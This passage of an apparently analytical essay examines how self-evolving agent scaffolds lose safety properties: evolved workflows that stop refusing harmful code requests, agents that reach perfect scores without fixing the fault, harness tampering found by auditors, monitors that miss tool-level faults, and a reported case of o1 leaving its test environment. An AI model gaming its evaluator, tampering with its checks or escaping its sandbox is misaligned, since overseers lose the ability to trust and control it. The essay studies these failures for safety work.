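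The evolved workflow, which looked harmless, has the model write three solutions independently and then picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured detailed solutions, so it could choose a working malicious program over one that only imitated malicious behaviour. Favouring complete solutions is useful on ordinary programming problems.

Extra attempts may also reduce refusals by themselves. If the last step never picks a refusal when it has another option, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. But the model ran at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated answers tend to be alike, so this is probably only part of the explanation. The experiment also compares one evolved workflow with its own starting point, and a hand-written workflow that picks among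 three answers might show the same drop.

An instruction to pay attention to safety in the last step helped a little, reducing the share of harmful results to 77.5% and raising refusals to 13.1%.

Notes that an agent writes for itself can have a similar effect. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. With these notes in the prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%.

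### Reused tools and side effects

The same paper tested agents that write tools and keep them for later. Each of the 25 cases had two similar tasks. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second involved a security risk that the tool, or the agent using it, had to handle. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool had a weakness in slightly more than half of these, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check.

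The rates ranged from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so its own result may be biased in its favor. With 25 cases, each case changes a model's rate by four points. A tool can do its first job correctly and pass the evaluator but still be unsafe for the next job.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that the earlier experiments did not establish whether evolution caused particular failures. They paired each evolving agent with a copy that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to 89 files about a fictional person, including emails, bank statements and health records. In each experiment, the evolving agent could rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools and skills, while the model's weights stayed frozen. It received feedback on whether it had completed its tasks,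 but never on whether it had acted safely.

Evolution raised task completion in the final tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. The evolved agents also failed 43.9% of the safety checks, while the unchanged copies failed none. That gap exaggerates the effect, because the test-building procedure searched for tasks on which the copy was safe and the evolved agent was not. Across all the task versions it tried, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the copies failed 833, or 24%. Even this comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat, since the procedure kept revising tasks to expose the evolved agents' failures.

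Changes to tools and skills were the most dangerous, leading to failures in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. For example, one evolved tool removed private details from its output only if the agent requested this. Tasks that used it still succeeded, so a task-completion score would not reveal the problem.

### Cost, unfamiliar inputs and a new model

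Meta Agent Search did not score agents on cost, so it did not penalize its best grid-puzzle agent for making up to 41 model calls per puzzle.

Including cost in the score creates a different risk, because safety checks add to the cost. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of an edit that stores a decision and reuses it until a particular version number changes. The edited agent passes the entire initial test suite at lower cost. But if circumstances change and the version number does not, the stored decision may be out of date, and the original tests would not show this.

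Unfamiliar inputs are hard to test for, but researchers can set aside tasks of a different kind from those used in the search. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, did this with two benchmarks, SecRepoBench and BaxBench, which check whether code works and whether it resists a known attack. They ran Meta-Harness with a score that counted only whether the code worked. On the tasks used in the search, security still rose by 3.3 points on one benchmark and 3.6 on the other. On unfamiliar tasks, it fell 3.4 and 7.1 points below the starting scaffold's level. Each set had only 28 or 30 tasks, so these differences amount to one or two tasks.

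There is even less evidence about unscored behaviour after someone replaces the model. When Zhang and colleagues moved the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents to other models, they reported only benchmark scores, as Hu and colleagues had for their agents. Even the scored behaviour did not always carry over. The best grid-puzzle agent found with GPT-3.5 solved 5.0% of the puzzles with Claude Haiku, compared with 6.3% for the hand-made Self-Refine, though this difference is well within the margin of error. A good score with the new model gives no assurance about refusals or side effects, which depend on the new model's training and on how it responds to prompts that the search developed for a different model.

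### Adding a property to the score

One remedy is to score the missing property as well, but this can improve it on the tasks the score covers without improving it elsewhere. Yu and colleagues applied the Darwin Gödel Machine's method with a single score that combined functionality and security. Security on SecRepoBench rose by 20 points on the search tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks it was no better than before the search.

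A single number also lets a large gain in one property hide a loss in another. Harmony Harness avoids this by keeping several scaffolds, each the best for a different balance of the two properties. It judges a scaffold *h* by its largest weighted shortfall:

$$g(h) = \max_j \ \lambda_j \left(z_j - f_j(h)\right)$$

where *f* is the scaffold's score on property *j*, *z* is the best score any scaffold has achieved on that property, and λ is the property's weight. Lower values are better. Suppose the best scores so far are 90 for functionality and 80 for security, and the weights are equal. A scaffold with scores of 90 and 50 has a total of 140, which beats the total of 136 for a scaffold with 68 on both. But the first scaffold's largest shortfall is 30 points and the second's is 22, so this method chooses the second.

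On the SecRepoBench search tasks, the starting scaffold produced code that was both working and secure 46.7% of the time. Harmony Harness raised this to 76.7%. A version that used a weighted sum reached 70.0%, and one that required a minimum level of security reached 60.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that a minimum requirement stops rewarding security improvements once a scaffold meets it. Harmony Harness improved security by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20.0 points on unfamiliar tasks. Part of the improvement came from other features of the method, such as storing general changes separately from those that suit only one benchmark.

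Safety and performance often improved together in these experiments, so making a scaffold safer does not always make it perform worse. The method still needs a reliable test for every property it protects. Known attacks provide such a test for secure code, but writing one for every side effect a personal assistant might have is much harder.

### High scores without the intended improvement

A score can also fail to measure the property it was designed for. Zhang and colleagues found this when using the Darwin Gödel Machine to repair a fault in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet used tools. When its prompt was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the tool, which the researchers call hallucination. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each, one for avoiding hallucination and one for using tools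 in every model call.

The search ran for 150 iterations. One agent partly solved the problem and averaged 1.67 points, while another got a perfect 2.0 without solving it. A search that returned its highest scorer would have chosen the second agent.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar problems in the published records of four systems. They define tampering as a change that makes an agent look better without improving it, or that breaks a rule about matters such as access or accurate records. The change need not be intended to deceive. They flagged at least one such change in 18.3% of iterations in AFlow, 63.1% in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% in Hyperagents and 84.6% in Automated Design of Agentic Systems.

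An automated auditor, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, made these judgements. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted tampering and harmless edits in real code changes. The auditor found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. One iteration can include many edits, and each harmless edit could trigger a false alarm. If errors are independent, the auditor would flag 48% of clean iterations that contain ten edits. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. The percentages based on the auditor's judgements are therefore good evidence that tampering occurs, but only a rough guide to how often.

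The flagged changes often survived selection. The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 of them in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some appeared in the first ten iterations and remained until the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

### Limits on what the search can change

Since no score covers everything, developers also restrict the search and the finished program, for example by protecting part of the code from editing. Lin, Deng and colleagues point out that the search can weaken or remove a safety check inside the editable code, just as it can change any other code there. They consider the problem less severe in Automated Design of Agentic Systems and AFlow, where people control the outer search loop, than in systems that can rewrite their own improvement procedure. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving self-improving systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate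 the rest and stop it.

Protecting code keeps its text unchanged, but the editable code may still be able to bypass it. ShinkaEvolve's limit on model calls works because candidates can reach the model only through a protected function. A protected filter for harmful answers would not give the same assurance if the editable code could return an answer without calling the filter.

Keeping the evaluator outside the editable code prevents a candidate from rewriting its own score, but it does not make the score a better measure. In the hallucination experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from agents that were editing themselves, and one agent still got a perfect score without fixing the problem. Such results were more common when the agents could see the checking code.

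A stricter rule for accepting changes has a similar limitation. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of accepted updates that made an agent worse from 12.4% to 6.2%, but they also raised the share of improvements the search missed from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards made the search stricter but no better at distinguishing good updates from bad ones. The tests used to choose updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

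### Limits on what the finished program can do

Other measures apply while the scaffold runs. The experiments described above did not test most of them separately as safety measures, so the argument for those is based on how the programs work.

A cap on model calls limits spending and stops endless loops, if each prompt and reply also has a maximum length. It would also have prevented AFlow from adding the extra attempts that made up its evolved workflow. But even a single call can cause harm. The workflow AFlow started from made one call and refused only 36.3% of the harmful requests.

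Restricting the type of output can be much tighter. If a protected function accepts only a whole number from 0 to 999, each run can convey at most

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

of information, while a page of text can contain thousands. A user of such a scaffold cannot receive a malicious program in one answer. The number may still be wrong, however, and a wrong number is dangerous if it sets the dose of a medicine. The restriction also covers only the official answer, so it does nothing about files that the scaffold changes or messages that it sends along the way. If the permitted output is free text or a program, the restriction achieves little.

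An agent without tools cannot delete files or send emails at the model's request. But the scaffold is itself a program, and ordinary Python code can open files and connect to the internet, so the scaffold's code must be restricted too. Text can also do harm when someone acts on it. RedCode-Gen tests whether an agent writes harmful code, so an agent can fail without running anything. Removing the model would prevent this kind of failure, but only some tasks can be done without one.

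A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks a program can reach. Zhang and colleagues ran all self-editing and testing in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access, and Hu and colleagues ran generated code in isolated containers. These measures protect the host computer and stop runs that take too long. They don't control what happens to the answer once it leaves the sandbox, and a time limit can't prevent harm that occurs before the limit is reached.

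A sandbox used during the search gives no protection afterwards unless the finished scaffold also runs in one. Even then, a useful assistant needs access to some real information. Many of the failures in *SEABench* involved files that the agent was allowed to read but should not have shared with a particular person. Preventing such failures requires rules about who may receive which information, as well as which files a program may open.

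Pinning the model version keeps θ fixed, so the scaffold always calls the same model and earlier tests of the scaffold remain relevant. The replies can still vary, and the model may behave differently on untested inputs. Providers withdraw old models, so a pinned version may become unavailable unless the user has a copy of the weights. When the model has to change, the user needs to repeat the safety tests as well as the benchmark.

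The scaffold also needs to be pinned to a fixed version. Lin, Deng and colleagues note that a safety test applies only to the version tested, so it may no longer be valid if the agent keeps editing itself after release. An agent that keeps learning from its users would need new tests after each change.

### Reviewing changes and watching runs

Human review can catch problems that no automatic test covers. Hu and colleagues inspected generated code by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates and accepts changes without human approval, but Zhang and colleagues monitored the runs. The system's archive records which version came from which, so a reviewer can trace a problem to the edit that introduced it and return to an earlier version.

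Small losses can accumulate. If reviewers accept any edit that lowers an agent's refusal rate by no more than 5% of its current value, 20 such edits could reduce the rate to 36% of its original value (0.95²⁰). Lin, Deng and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole line of descent, because comparing each version only with the previous one would miss the trend. Comparing each new version with the original would be a simple way to do this.

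Language models can help people review large volumes of code. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the most thorough auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 86.7% of the planted tampering when it had to search a whole code change, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. Its review cost about 30 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna's. Such an auditor could choose which changes a person should read first, but it would still miss about one in eight planted cases.

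Another option is to monitor the model's written reasoning while the agent runs. Das and colleagues built a monitor that uses two small classifiers and a language model to look for unresolved risks in that reasoning. With Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools and skills. The model's reasoning can look normal when the fault is inside a tool.

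It is still unknown how far automatic measures can replace people. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human input.

### Whether readable code makes a scaffold safer

People or models can review changes only if they can understand the code. Hu and colleagues count readable code as a safety advantage and expect explicit workflows to make agents easier to control and audit. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could make the logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret, which would make oversight harder.

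Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, but the two statements are about different kinds of program. Meta Agent Search writes each agent as a single function, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps adding edits to a whole code repository. The warning is more relevant to repeated editing. Xu's self-editing agent grew about tenfold in seven rounds, which suggests that complexity can build up quickly.

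Neither paper measured how well people understood the evolved code, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it suggests that the code is readable. The auditors found most of the planted tampering by reading code, so those changes left visible traces. A careful reader could also notice that the *SEABench* tool removes private details only on request.

Code that looks similar can behave very differently. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much evolved scaffolds differed in code and how much they differed in functionality and security scores. A small change to a prompt can have a large effect, so reviewers can't assume that a short edit is safe.

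Reading the code is most useful for finding out what a scaffold can do. It can show which tools the model has, which files the program opens, how many calls it may make and whether anything checks the answer. It does not show what the model will reply. The code of AFlow's evolved workflow shows that it writes three solutions and picks one, but Shao, Ren and colleagues had to run it on harmful requests to find that it refused only 5.6% of them.

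## Whether a model call makes a narrow product general

Zhang and colleagues count the narrow focus of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search among its safeguards, because the search aims only to improve scores on particular coding benchmarks and changes only the agent's own Python code. They also point out that Python can express any computation, so the search could in principle build any program. Both statements are correct, but they rely on different ideas of what makes a system narrow.

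### Four meanings of "narrow"

A program has narrow selection if the search scored it on only one kind of task. It has narrow parts if none of its components can do much beyond that task, and narrow effects if it can return or change only a few kinds of thing in use. It has fixed behaviour if the search alone determined how it responds when run.

A program can be narrow in only some of these ways. Similarly, an employer who hires people with a typing test selects for one skill but gets a person with many others. If the job only lets that person fill in one form, the person's effects at work are narrow, whatever they could do elsewhere.

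| Program | Selected for | Parts | Can return or change | Behaviour fixed when the search ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Packing 26 circles into a square | Numerical libraries | 26 radii and 52 coordinates | Yes, apart from random draws |
| Code-only game policy | High reward in one text game | Standard Python and numerical libraries | One move at a time | Yes |
| Move checker | Legal moves in one text game | Rules in code and a general model | One move at a time, nearly always legal | The rules, but not the choice of move |
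| AIME scaffold | 30 competition problems | Prompts, voting code and a general model | Free text, or a number from 0 to 999 if a further step extracts it | The order of calls, but not the replies |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's agent | A coding benchmark | Tools, control logic and a general model | Anything its command line can reach | No, the model chooses each action |

Selection was narrow for all five programs, so that sense of "narrow" doesn't distinguish them. Narrow selection is also a poor guide to what a program can do. Zhang and colleagues evolved one agent on Python exercises alone, and it still did well in programming languages that the search had never used. Hu and colleagues found mathematics agents that also worked on reading questions, and they presented this success as evidence of generality.

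A frozen model with all randomness switched off gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so its behaviour is fixed too. But the game policy's responses come from code that the search selected, while a scaffold's come mostly from model weights that the search did not produce and could not change.

### General-purpose models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also defines general-purpose models and general-purpose systems separately. Under *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. A general-purpose AI system is one that uses such a model and also has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes".

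The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explains how the Commission would decide which models count as general-purpose. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. PYMNTS, a business news site, adds that a model above this threshold does not count if its developer trained it only for a specific task, such as transcribing speech.

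Even small language models can pass the test. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with eight billion weights reaches 10²³ operations after about two trillion tokens, a modest amount today. Most models called by evolved scaffolds are therefore probably general-purpose models under the Act.

A scaffold that contains a general model must also be able to serve a variety of purposes to count as a general-purpose system. The move checker can play only one game, so it probably fails this condition. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can take on almost any programming job, so it probably meets the condition. The AIME scaffold is harder to classify, because the definition sets no minimum number of purposes and does not require the system to serve them well. The circle-packing program takes no input, so it may not be an AI system under the Act, which defines AI systems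 as those that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

The Commission has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it gives the "only preliminary" view that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and forms an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and those for AI systems both apply. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026).

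For a company that sells an agent, this classification may matter less than what the agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) observes that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but that providers' legal duties differ with the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while the provider of an agent with the same design that drafts blog posts has much lighter duties. The paper therefore advises providers to begin by listing all of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

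The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can declare a narrow purpose for a system that could do much more. The Act partly accounts for this by defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

### An argument that scaffolds are general

The worry about evolved scaffolds can be set out as an argument with four premises:

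1. A search product is narrow because its optimization ends with the search or stays in one domain.
2. An evolved scaffold calls a general model in use.
3. With feedback and tools, those calls search for plans afresh on each input.
4. Neither the code nor the evaluator confines that search.

If all four are true, the product performs general optimization at run time. It can search for ways to reach any goal given in its input, in any subject and with any kind of output, even though the search that created it rewarded performance on only one task.

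### Why optimization can make a system narrow

Ordinary search products can stay narrow in two ways. In Google's scheduling rule, optimization ended with the search, and the finished rule only calculates a score. The circle-packing program still optimizes every time it runs, but it can adjust only 78 numbers. Optimizing at run time therefore doesn't by itself make a product general, since a program can optimize intensively within a small domain.

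The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI can consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. He expects optimization to generally produce narrow products, because optimizing a system for one task limits what else it can do. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities outside the task take resources to build and run, so a search that penalizes resource use will leave them out. Drexler expects abilities far from the task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent".

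This reasoning holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalises resource use and effects outside the task. Most searches for scaffolds penalise neither. Even if they did, the search shapes only the scaffold. A model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't increase the penalty for a call about geometry, and the search couldn't remove that knowledge from a frozen model anyway. Penalising calls can eliminate unnecessary ones, or favour a smaller model if the search can choose between models, but it can't make a model narrower.

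Drexler also argues that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task. A translation system may benefit from knowing history and chemistry, but it only translates. Machine translation is a good example because its developers trained the whole system to translate. Given the sentence "Write a poem about the sea", it produces that sentence in French. A general model might write the poem, because it was trained to follow instructions. A scaffold can tell the model to translate, but that instruction and the user's sentence are both text in the same prompt, so the model may follow either.

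### Whether the calls search for plans

An evolved scaffold calls a general model by design, although a search could also offer its candidates a specialised one. If the only available model transcribed speech, the argument that a model call makes the scaffold general would not apply.

It is less clear that the calls search for plans. Hu and colleagues define agentic systems as ones that solve tasks by planning, using tools and working through several steps, but not every scaffold does all of this. The AIME scaffold has no tools and gets no feedback from outside the model. It runs a small search when it chooses among its three reviewed solutions, but these are answers to one problem, not plans of action. A model's written reasoning may also cover several approaches, but the model can't test any of them before the code makes the next call.

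The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent fits the premise much better. Its prompt gives the location of some code, describes a problem and explains how to run the tests. The model then chooses commands one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next. If a repair fails the tests, it can look for a different cause. With ten plausible commands at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, whereas the AIME scaffold always makes its calls in the same order. The model builds and revises a plan for a goal it first receives in the prompt, without examining all those sequences.

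The move checker is closer to the AIME scaffold. When the code rejects a move, the model gets feedback and can try again, but it still only chooses the next move in a game.

### What confines the search

The move checker is a useful example of how code can confine a general model. Lou and colleagues compare it to a rejection sampler, a procedure that keeps drawing until it gets an acceptable result. Suppose that the model proposes output *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and that the code asks again until the output belongs to an accepted set *A*. The scaffold then returns each accepted output with probability

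$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} p(b)}$$

and never returns anything outside *A*. In practice, the scaffold adds a warning to the prompt after an illegal move, which changes the probabilities but not the accepted set. The code decides what is possible, and the model decides what is likely within those limits.

The confinement is stronger when the accepted set excludes more of the model's possible outputs. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, and a three-digit answer has 1,000 possible values, but an agent with an unrestricted command line accepts almost any command the model can write.

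A product with a small set of outputs can still have large effects, because a person or another machine may act on its answer. Repeated runs can also produce a longer output. At about 10 bits per answer, 1,000 runs can carry about 10,000 bits, enough for a short computer program. But someone would have to request the program piece by piece and put it together, which is much harder than asking a chatbot for all of it.

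The evaluator influenced which scaffold the search kept, but it does not check or limit what that scaffold does in later runs. The same is true for the circle-packing program, which stays narrow because of its code.

The premise leaves out two other possible restraints, the model's training and the permissions on the computer that runs the agent. A model may refuse a harmful request, but evolution can make refusals less common, as happened after the AFlow search. Permissions are more dependable because they apply whether or not the model refuses. An agent in a sandbox may still search for ways to reach any goal it is given, but it has fewer means of carrying them out.

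The argument therefore holds for an agent loop that has a command line with broad permissions, but not for a fixed pipeline that can return only a whole number, because that pipeline doesn't plan actions and its code allows very few outputs. The argument holds only partly for a fixed pipeline that returns free text, which can produce text on any subject, including instructions or a program, but can't test a plan or carry one out.

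### A ready-made optimizer

Before evolved scaffolds existed, researchers had considered whether an optimized system might contain an optimizer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied whether training a neural network could produce a network that itself optimizes. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

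Under this definition, a system can be the result of optimization without being an optimizer. A bottle cap holds water in because a person looked for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search. Google's scheduling rule was also produced by optimization and does not search. The circle-packing program, however, is an optimizer, because its code contains an objective, the total of the radii, and searches for arrangements that increase it.

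Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its measure of success the base objective. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its own goal the mesa-objective. The two objectives can agree during training and differ later. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score doesn't distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that looks for red things would go to the wrong place.

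Program search has a similar structure. The search is the base optimizer, and the evaluator's score is the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a system's output no longer depends on the base objective. The same is true of a scaffold after the search. A scaffold selected for passing tests may have become better at repairing software, or only at satisfying the kinds of test the search used.

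The two cases differ in where the inner optimizer comes from. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that training might create one without anyone intending it, and they describe the conditions for this as very poorly understood. A search for scaffolds doesn't have to create one, because people give the candidates a function for querying a finished model, and the search finds ways to use it.

The language model that a scaffold calls is not a mesa-optimizer in the sense used in "Risks from Learned Optimization", which applies the term to the whole trained network, not to a subsystem or smaller agent inside it. The model is a subsystem of the scaffold, and often another company trained it for other purposes. The complete scaffold could count as a mesa-optimizer if it searches for plans, since the program search selected the whole scaffold.

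A ready-made optimizer is easier to find than one hidden in a network's weights, because an engineer can see the model call in the code, record every prompt and read the goal in ordinary language. The model may still not pursue the goal as its author intended. If so, the search can change the prompt or add a check, but it can't correct the weights. Any fault in the model is also likely to appear in other products that use it.

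Hubinger and colleagues' concern about unintended optimization still partly applies. Developers who provide a model-calling function know that the finished program may use a general model, but they may not expect the search to combine that function with a loop and a way of running code, turning a program meant to answer questions into one that pursues plans.

### If the model was available anyway

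Anyone who can run the AIME scaffold could also send a question straight to gpt-4.1-nano. The general ability was available before the search began, so it seems odd to attribute it to the scaffold. This objection is strong for this scaffold because a direct question gives the user more freedom than a program that puts every request through mathematical solvers, reviewers and an editor.

The objection is weaker for an agent, because a model without a scaffold can only return text. A scaffold can give the model tools, so that its text becomes a command that changes a file. The scaffold can also store results and call the model again until a long job is finished.

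Third, a scaffold can build a model into a product. Nannini and colleagues describe accounting agents that read invoices, compare them with purchase orders and trigger payments through a bank's software interface. In a chat window, the same model could explain how to pay an invoice but would have no access to the company's bank account. The people affected by such a product may not know that it contains a general model.

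This reply shows that scaffolds matter, but it doesn't show that evolving them matters. People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and gave it a command line, so it could already pursue many kinds of goals. The evolutionary search made it more effective, but a hand-written agent with the same tools and success rate would raise the same concerns.

A separate concern is that evolution can give a program powers its developers did not plan. For example, some candidates in the grid-puzzle and mathematics searches tried to run code written by the inner model. One could measure what a search has added by comparing the finished scaffold with the best simple scaffold for the same model, rather than with the model alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine has so far had little effect on the outside world because Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the evolved agents in real software projects.

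### Removing, replacing and redirecting the model

Three thought experiments make the differences between the five programs easier to see. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

If the model is removed, the circle-packing program and the code-only game policy work exactly as before. The move checker no longer has a model to choose moves, but the search also produced a function that proposes legal moves, so an engineer could use that function to keep playing, probably badly. The AIME scaffold replaces every missing reply with a fixed sentence, finds no answer and returns 000 for every problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent does nothing, because its tools run only when the model issues commands.

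Removing the model shows how much a program depends on it, but dependence alone doesn't make a program general. An app that turns speech into subtitles stops working without its speech model, and that model may do nothing except transcribe speech.

Replacing the model with a stronger one does not affect the two programs without model calls, but it makes the AIME scaffold more accurate, as Lange and colleagues found when they moved it to larger models. They took this as evidence that the search had found general strategies instead of tricks for one model. The scaffold's abilities can therefore grow after the search without any change to its code, and the evaluator will never have scored the scaffold with the new model.

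How much switching to a stronger model matters depends on what the scaffold can do. A scaffold that can return only a number will return better numbers, but one with a command line may complete jobs that it could not before, including harmful ones. An earlier test in which the agent failed at a dangerous task would no longer be reassuring, though a restriction on which files the agent can open would still apply.

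Replacing the model could also have legal consequences. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. A replacement that the provider planned and assessed in advance might therefore not count. Nannini and colleagues think agents whose behaviour drifts while running pose a harder problem. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace that drift.

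The last experiment keeps the code and the model and changes only the user's text. The circle-packing program accepts no text. The game policy takes a description of one game, so a request for a business letter would make it fail or return a meaningless move. The move checker might pass the request to its model, but its code should reject a letter as an illegal move.

The AIME scaffold would send the request through all seven calls, still prompting the model for mathematics, and would discard a final reply without a boxed number. But a user could ask for both a letter and a boxed number, and if the reply contained both, the scaffold would return all of it. Adding a step that returned only the number would prevent this.

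The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent doesn't need such a trick, because its prompt already has a place for a problem statement. The user could replace the description of a software fault with a request to build a website or collect every password on the computer. Unless the model refuses or the computer blocks its commands, the agent will work on the new goal with the same tools. Changing only the stated goal is the most direct test of general optimization. The agent passes this test easily, while the AIME scaffold passes only for goals it can meet by writing text.

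### Bounded services and the pull towards agents

Developers may not choose narrow products even if such products are possible, but Drexler expects developers to have good reasons to choose them. Customers want particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. If AI can develop new services on demand, Drexler sees no compelling need for a general agent that improves itself. AI development might produce such agents, but it would not require them.

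AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is close to what Drexler had in mind, since a general system developed it and a narrow program now does the scheduling. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the roles of developer and product by using one agent to solve tasks and edit itself. But the version with a fixed designer showed that much of the improvement did not depend on combining these roles.

Drexler's report appeared in 2019, before developers could adapt one general language model to thousands of jobs. This has changed the economics. Suppose that a general model costs *G* to train and *a* to adapt to each service, while a specialised system costs *T* to train for each one. The general model is cheaper to develop once the number of services exceeds

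$$n = \frac{G}{T - a}$$

If the general model costs $50 million plus $10,000 to adapt it to each service, and a specialised system costs $1 million per service, the general model is cheaper for 51 or more services. A company that rents an existing model doesn't pay for its training up front, so renting may be cheaper even for one service.

The formula leaves out the services' running costs, which often favour specialised programs, as they did with the code-only game policies. Developers therefore have a reason to use a general model to create a service and then replace that model with plain code or a smaller model, if the service has many users and the task allows it.

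General models also weaken one of the controls Drexler proposed. If a system has to request each ability from a separate service, its requests can reveal what it is doing. Drexler's example is a food-production system that requests help with neurotoxins. In an evolved scaffold, requests about recipes and poisons would both go to the same language model. Developers can still record the calls, but a monitor has to understand the prompts, not just note which service the scaffold used.

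Drexler acknowledges that bounded components can combine into fully general mechanisms and behave in unexpected ways. An agent loop is a simple example. Neither a command line nor a single model call can carry out a long plan alone, but together they can when a few lines of code connect them.

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that bounded tools would remain popular. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses the distinction between tools and agents made by Holden Karnofsky, who argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

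Part of Branwen's case is economic. People usually want the result and not just advice about how to get it, and a person who has to approve every step slows the process down. If a share *f* of the total time goes on human approval, then making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{f}$$

If human approval takes half of a process's total time, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. As the AI improves, its users lose more by waiting for a person.

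Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to examine, how long to think and when to use outside software, memory or the internet. Evolved scaffolds give models several of these choices. An agent can behave like a tool by only giving an answer, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

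In program search, a space that allows agent loops also contains fixed pipelines and programs without model calls, so its best program is at least as good as the best of those. But a real search tests only a small part of the space and may never find that program. The best program may also be one of the simpler ones, like the ordinary search algorithm that solved the Game of 24.

A useful agent can include parts that aren't agents themselves. Developers can make an agent by training a model to predict text and then running it in a loop, with the memory, tools and stopping rule all outside the model. They can then remove or restrict those parts without retraining the model. Branwen thinks this separation may not hold, because a sufficiently intelligent tool would contain planners of its own. Branwen adds that GPT-3 made this seem less theoretical by imitating agents after being trained only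 to predict text.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a more recent statement of Branwen's side. It argues that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, and that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, restricting the scaffold will become harder as models improve, because more of the initiative will come from the model itself.

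*Tools want to become agents* makes an older and simpler argument that can apply to program search. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan its owner could carry out with the resources available, that plan may be to use the AI as an agent, since the AI is one of those resources. A designer searching for the best program is in a similar position whenever the candidate programs can call a general model. In ShinkaEvolve's search on competition mathematics, for example, one of the strongest scaffolds used all ten model calls allowed per problem.
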